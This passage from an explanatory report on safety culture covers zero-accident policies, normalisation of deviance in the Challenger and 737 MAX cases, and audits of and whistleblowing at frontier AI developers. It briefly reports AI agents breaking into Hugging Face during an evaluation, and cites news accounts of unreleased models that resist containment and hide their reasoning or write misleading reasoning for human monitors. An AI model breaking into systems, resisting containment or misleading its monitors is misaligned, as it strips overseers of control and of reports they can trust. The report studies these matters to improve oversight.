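*UK construction safety* (Sherratt and Dainty, 2017), the best-known study of whether such policies backfire, used four years of official accident data to compare large construction firms with and without zero-accident policies. People working under a zero-accident policy appeared slightly more likely to die or suffer a life-changing injury. Sherratt and Dainty advised caution about this result, and it doesn't show that the policies caused the accidents, since firms with more dangerous projects may be more likely to adopt them. Neucom objects that the comparison ignored the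 conditions, practices and culture on each site, so a firm that had only adopted a slogan could count the same as one that had changed how it worked.

Deaths are much harder to hide than sprains, so comparing their rates can reveal under-reporting. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen studied Finnish construction from 1977 to 1991 and found a strong negative correlation, about −0.8, between the reported accident rate and the death rate. Under-reporting could explain this, but so could changes in the industry over those 15 years.

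Minor and major accidents can also have different causes. Construction Management's *Is it time to embrace 'Safety Differently'?* describes an argument, associated with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, that the zero-harm model is mistaken because research has not linked eliminating minor accidents to preventing fatal ones. In April 2010, managers visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people.

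Other research favours zero-accident strategies. *The importance of commitment, communication, culture and learning* (Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 8,819 managers and workers at 27 companies that had committed to preventing all accidents. According to OSHwiki, an EU encyclopedia of workplace safety, all 27 had high levels of safety communication, culture and learning. OSHwiki also cites an aluminium company that adopted the strategy and won recognition as the world's safest smelter.

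These cases suggest that a company can aim for zero and still talk openly about its failures. They are weak evidence that the aim reduces harm, because every company in the study had adopted it. Companies that join a study of safety successes are also unlikely to be typical. The project's summary by TNO (2015), a Dutch research organisation, says its purpose was to find success factors, good practices and challenges, rather than to test whether the strategy works.

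This evidence gives the clinics good reason not to pay anyone for reaching zero, though little reason to ban the word. They could instead reward reports that lead to repairs.

### When people get used to warnings

An organisation that openly accepts some failures may also start treating warning signs as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle.

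Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rings, which they had not expected. They studied the damage, decided there was still a safety margin, and kept flying. As later flights brought more damage, they and their managers came to accept more of it as normal. In 1985, after worse damage, NASA formally prohibited further launches until the problem was resolved, then waived the prohibition for each flight that followed. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against launching in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. Their managers overruled them, a joint failed, and seven astronauts died.

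Vaughan argued that the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures and sincerely thought the risk acceptable. Other accounts put more weight on the pressure to keep to the launch schedule. Either way, 24 successful flights had made the joints look safer than they were. If each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen about 38% of the time.

Regulators can make this mistake too, as the FAA did when it let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after estimating that there might be many more crashes. OpenAI's staff made a similar decision when they let an evaluation continue despite a warning, weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. That one decision doesn't establish a pattern, though it could be the start of one, and it is easier to judge in hindsight.

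Limits are harder to relax when people write them down before the data arrive. If the clinics have set a limit of ten urgent patients sent home a year, a manager who wants to tolerate an eleventh has to ask for a new limit and give reasons. Without a written limit, the manager might accept the eleventh because it seems little worse than ten.

Acceptances should also expire, as in the clinics' rule. The shuttle waivers show that expiry achieves little when renewal is automatic, so renewal should require new evidence. The clinics could also send a second renewal to the next level of management, which would stop an owner from accepting the same "temporary" risk for years.

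Somebody also needs the authority to stop a launch or switch off a system. The booster engineers could advise against the launch but could not prevent it. One question in NIST's playbook is whether the person who receives concerns about an AI system can modify, limit or stop its use. The clinics could let any nurse switch the triage assistant off for an hour and take over its cases. If a stop costs £500 in extra nursing, the policy pays for itself if at least one stop in 400 prevents a £200,000 injury. The policy will work only if nurses know that nobody will punish them for a false alarm.

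### Safety culture at AI developers

Outsiders have little systematic evidence about whether frontier AI developers work this way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine whole companies, because a well-controlled public model can exist alongside riskier internal ones. The audits would cover safety culture. If staff say in interviews that colleagues cut corners in one area, that would be a clue that safeguards may be missing there.

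One suggestion is to assess slow-changing matters such as culture in depth once or twice a year, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents. Yearly reviews may be too infrequent for a fast-growing company. If a developer doubles its staff in a year, at least half its staff at the second review will have joined since the first.

The depth of the assessment depends on the level of the audit:

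- At the lowest of four levels, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and ask key staff about the company's structure and reporting lines.
- At the next level, they spend months at the company, at a cost of perhaps $1 million or more. They interview staff in several departments to compare what people do with what the policies require.
- An assessment of safety culture across the company comes only at the third level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level was not yet feasible, though it might be by early 2027 with enough investment.
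- The fourth level is meant to detect even determined deception, and they thought it might be ready in late 2027 at the earliest.

An audit at the second level could therefore find sloppiness but would probably miss a sustained effort to hide something. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels, and even rewards, for whistleblowers as one way to uncover what a company withholds.

For now, some of the evidence comes from journalists. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, because these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others think the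 companies should stop training new models. Sources also described models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but few compared with the thousands of people the two companies employ, and some of the sources work elsewhere. The article is good evidence that serious doubts exist, but not of how common they are. It is also ambiguous evidence about culture, because employees who think a model is dangerous and argue about it are doing what a good safety culture requires. It is more worrying that multiple employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, because people who expect their managers to ignore them have less reason to report anything.

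OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company may hold back even when this is expensive, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. Both responses concern what the companies do with their models. To learn about their reporting culture, the companies could ask all employees anonymously whether they think the strongest model is safe to release and whether they would feel safe telling their manager what they think. Publishing the results every few months would cost little and would show whether doubts were spreading.

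Secrecy makes reporting harder. According to Hatz's review of nuclear lessons for AI, Zaidi and Dafoe use the early nuclear era to argue that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberations. AI developers have good reasons to limit who knows about their strongest models, since spies and thieves want to steal them. But fewer people can then notice a problem or challenge a bad decision.

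Since January 2026, California has required large developers to give employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers. Developers must also send monthly updates to the person who made the report. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not be covered.

### Evidence that these practices reduce AI harm

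No published study appears to show that an inventory, a risk owner, a reporting system or a culture programme has reduced harm from AI. The case for them rests mostly on experience in other industries, and even there the evidence is often indirect. For example, flying became much safer after 1976, but better engines, cockpit warning systems and pilot training arrived in the same decades as confidential reporting, so it is hard to tell how much reporting contributed.

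Researchers could test some of these practices directly. Suppose AI triage causes an average of one serious injury per clinic per year, and a new reporting system would prevent 30% of them. A year-long trial that assigned clinics at random would need about 150 clinics with the system and 150 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would have to count injuries from hospital records rather than staff reports, because a successful system could make clinics appear more dangerous by increasing reports even as injuries fell.

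Frontier developers can't run such a trial for catastrophes, because there are only a few developers and the events are too rare. They could measure intermediate steps, such as the share of deliberately planted faults that staff report and how long it takes for a report to lead to a changed safeguard. In the meantime, a list of systems and a three-minute form take so little effort that even a small benefit would justify them. A permanent audit team is harder to justify without evidence, except where a failure could kill people.
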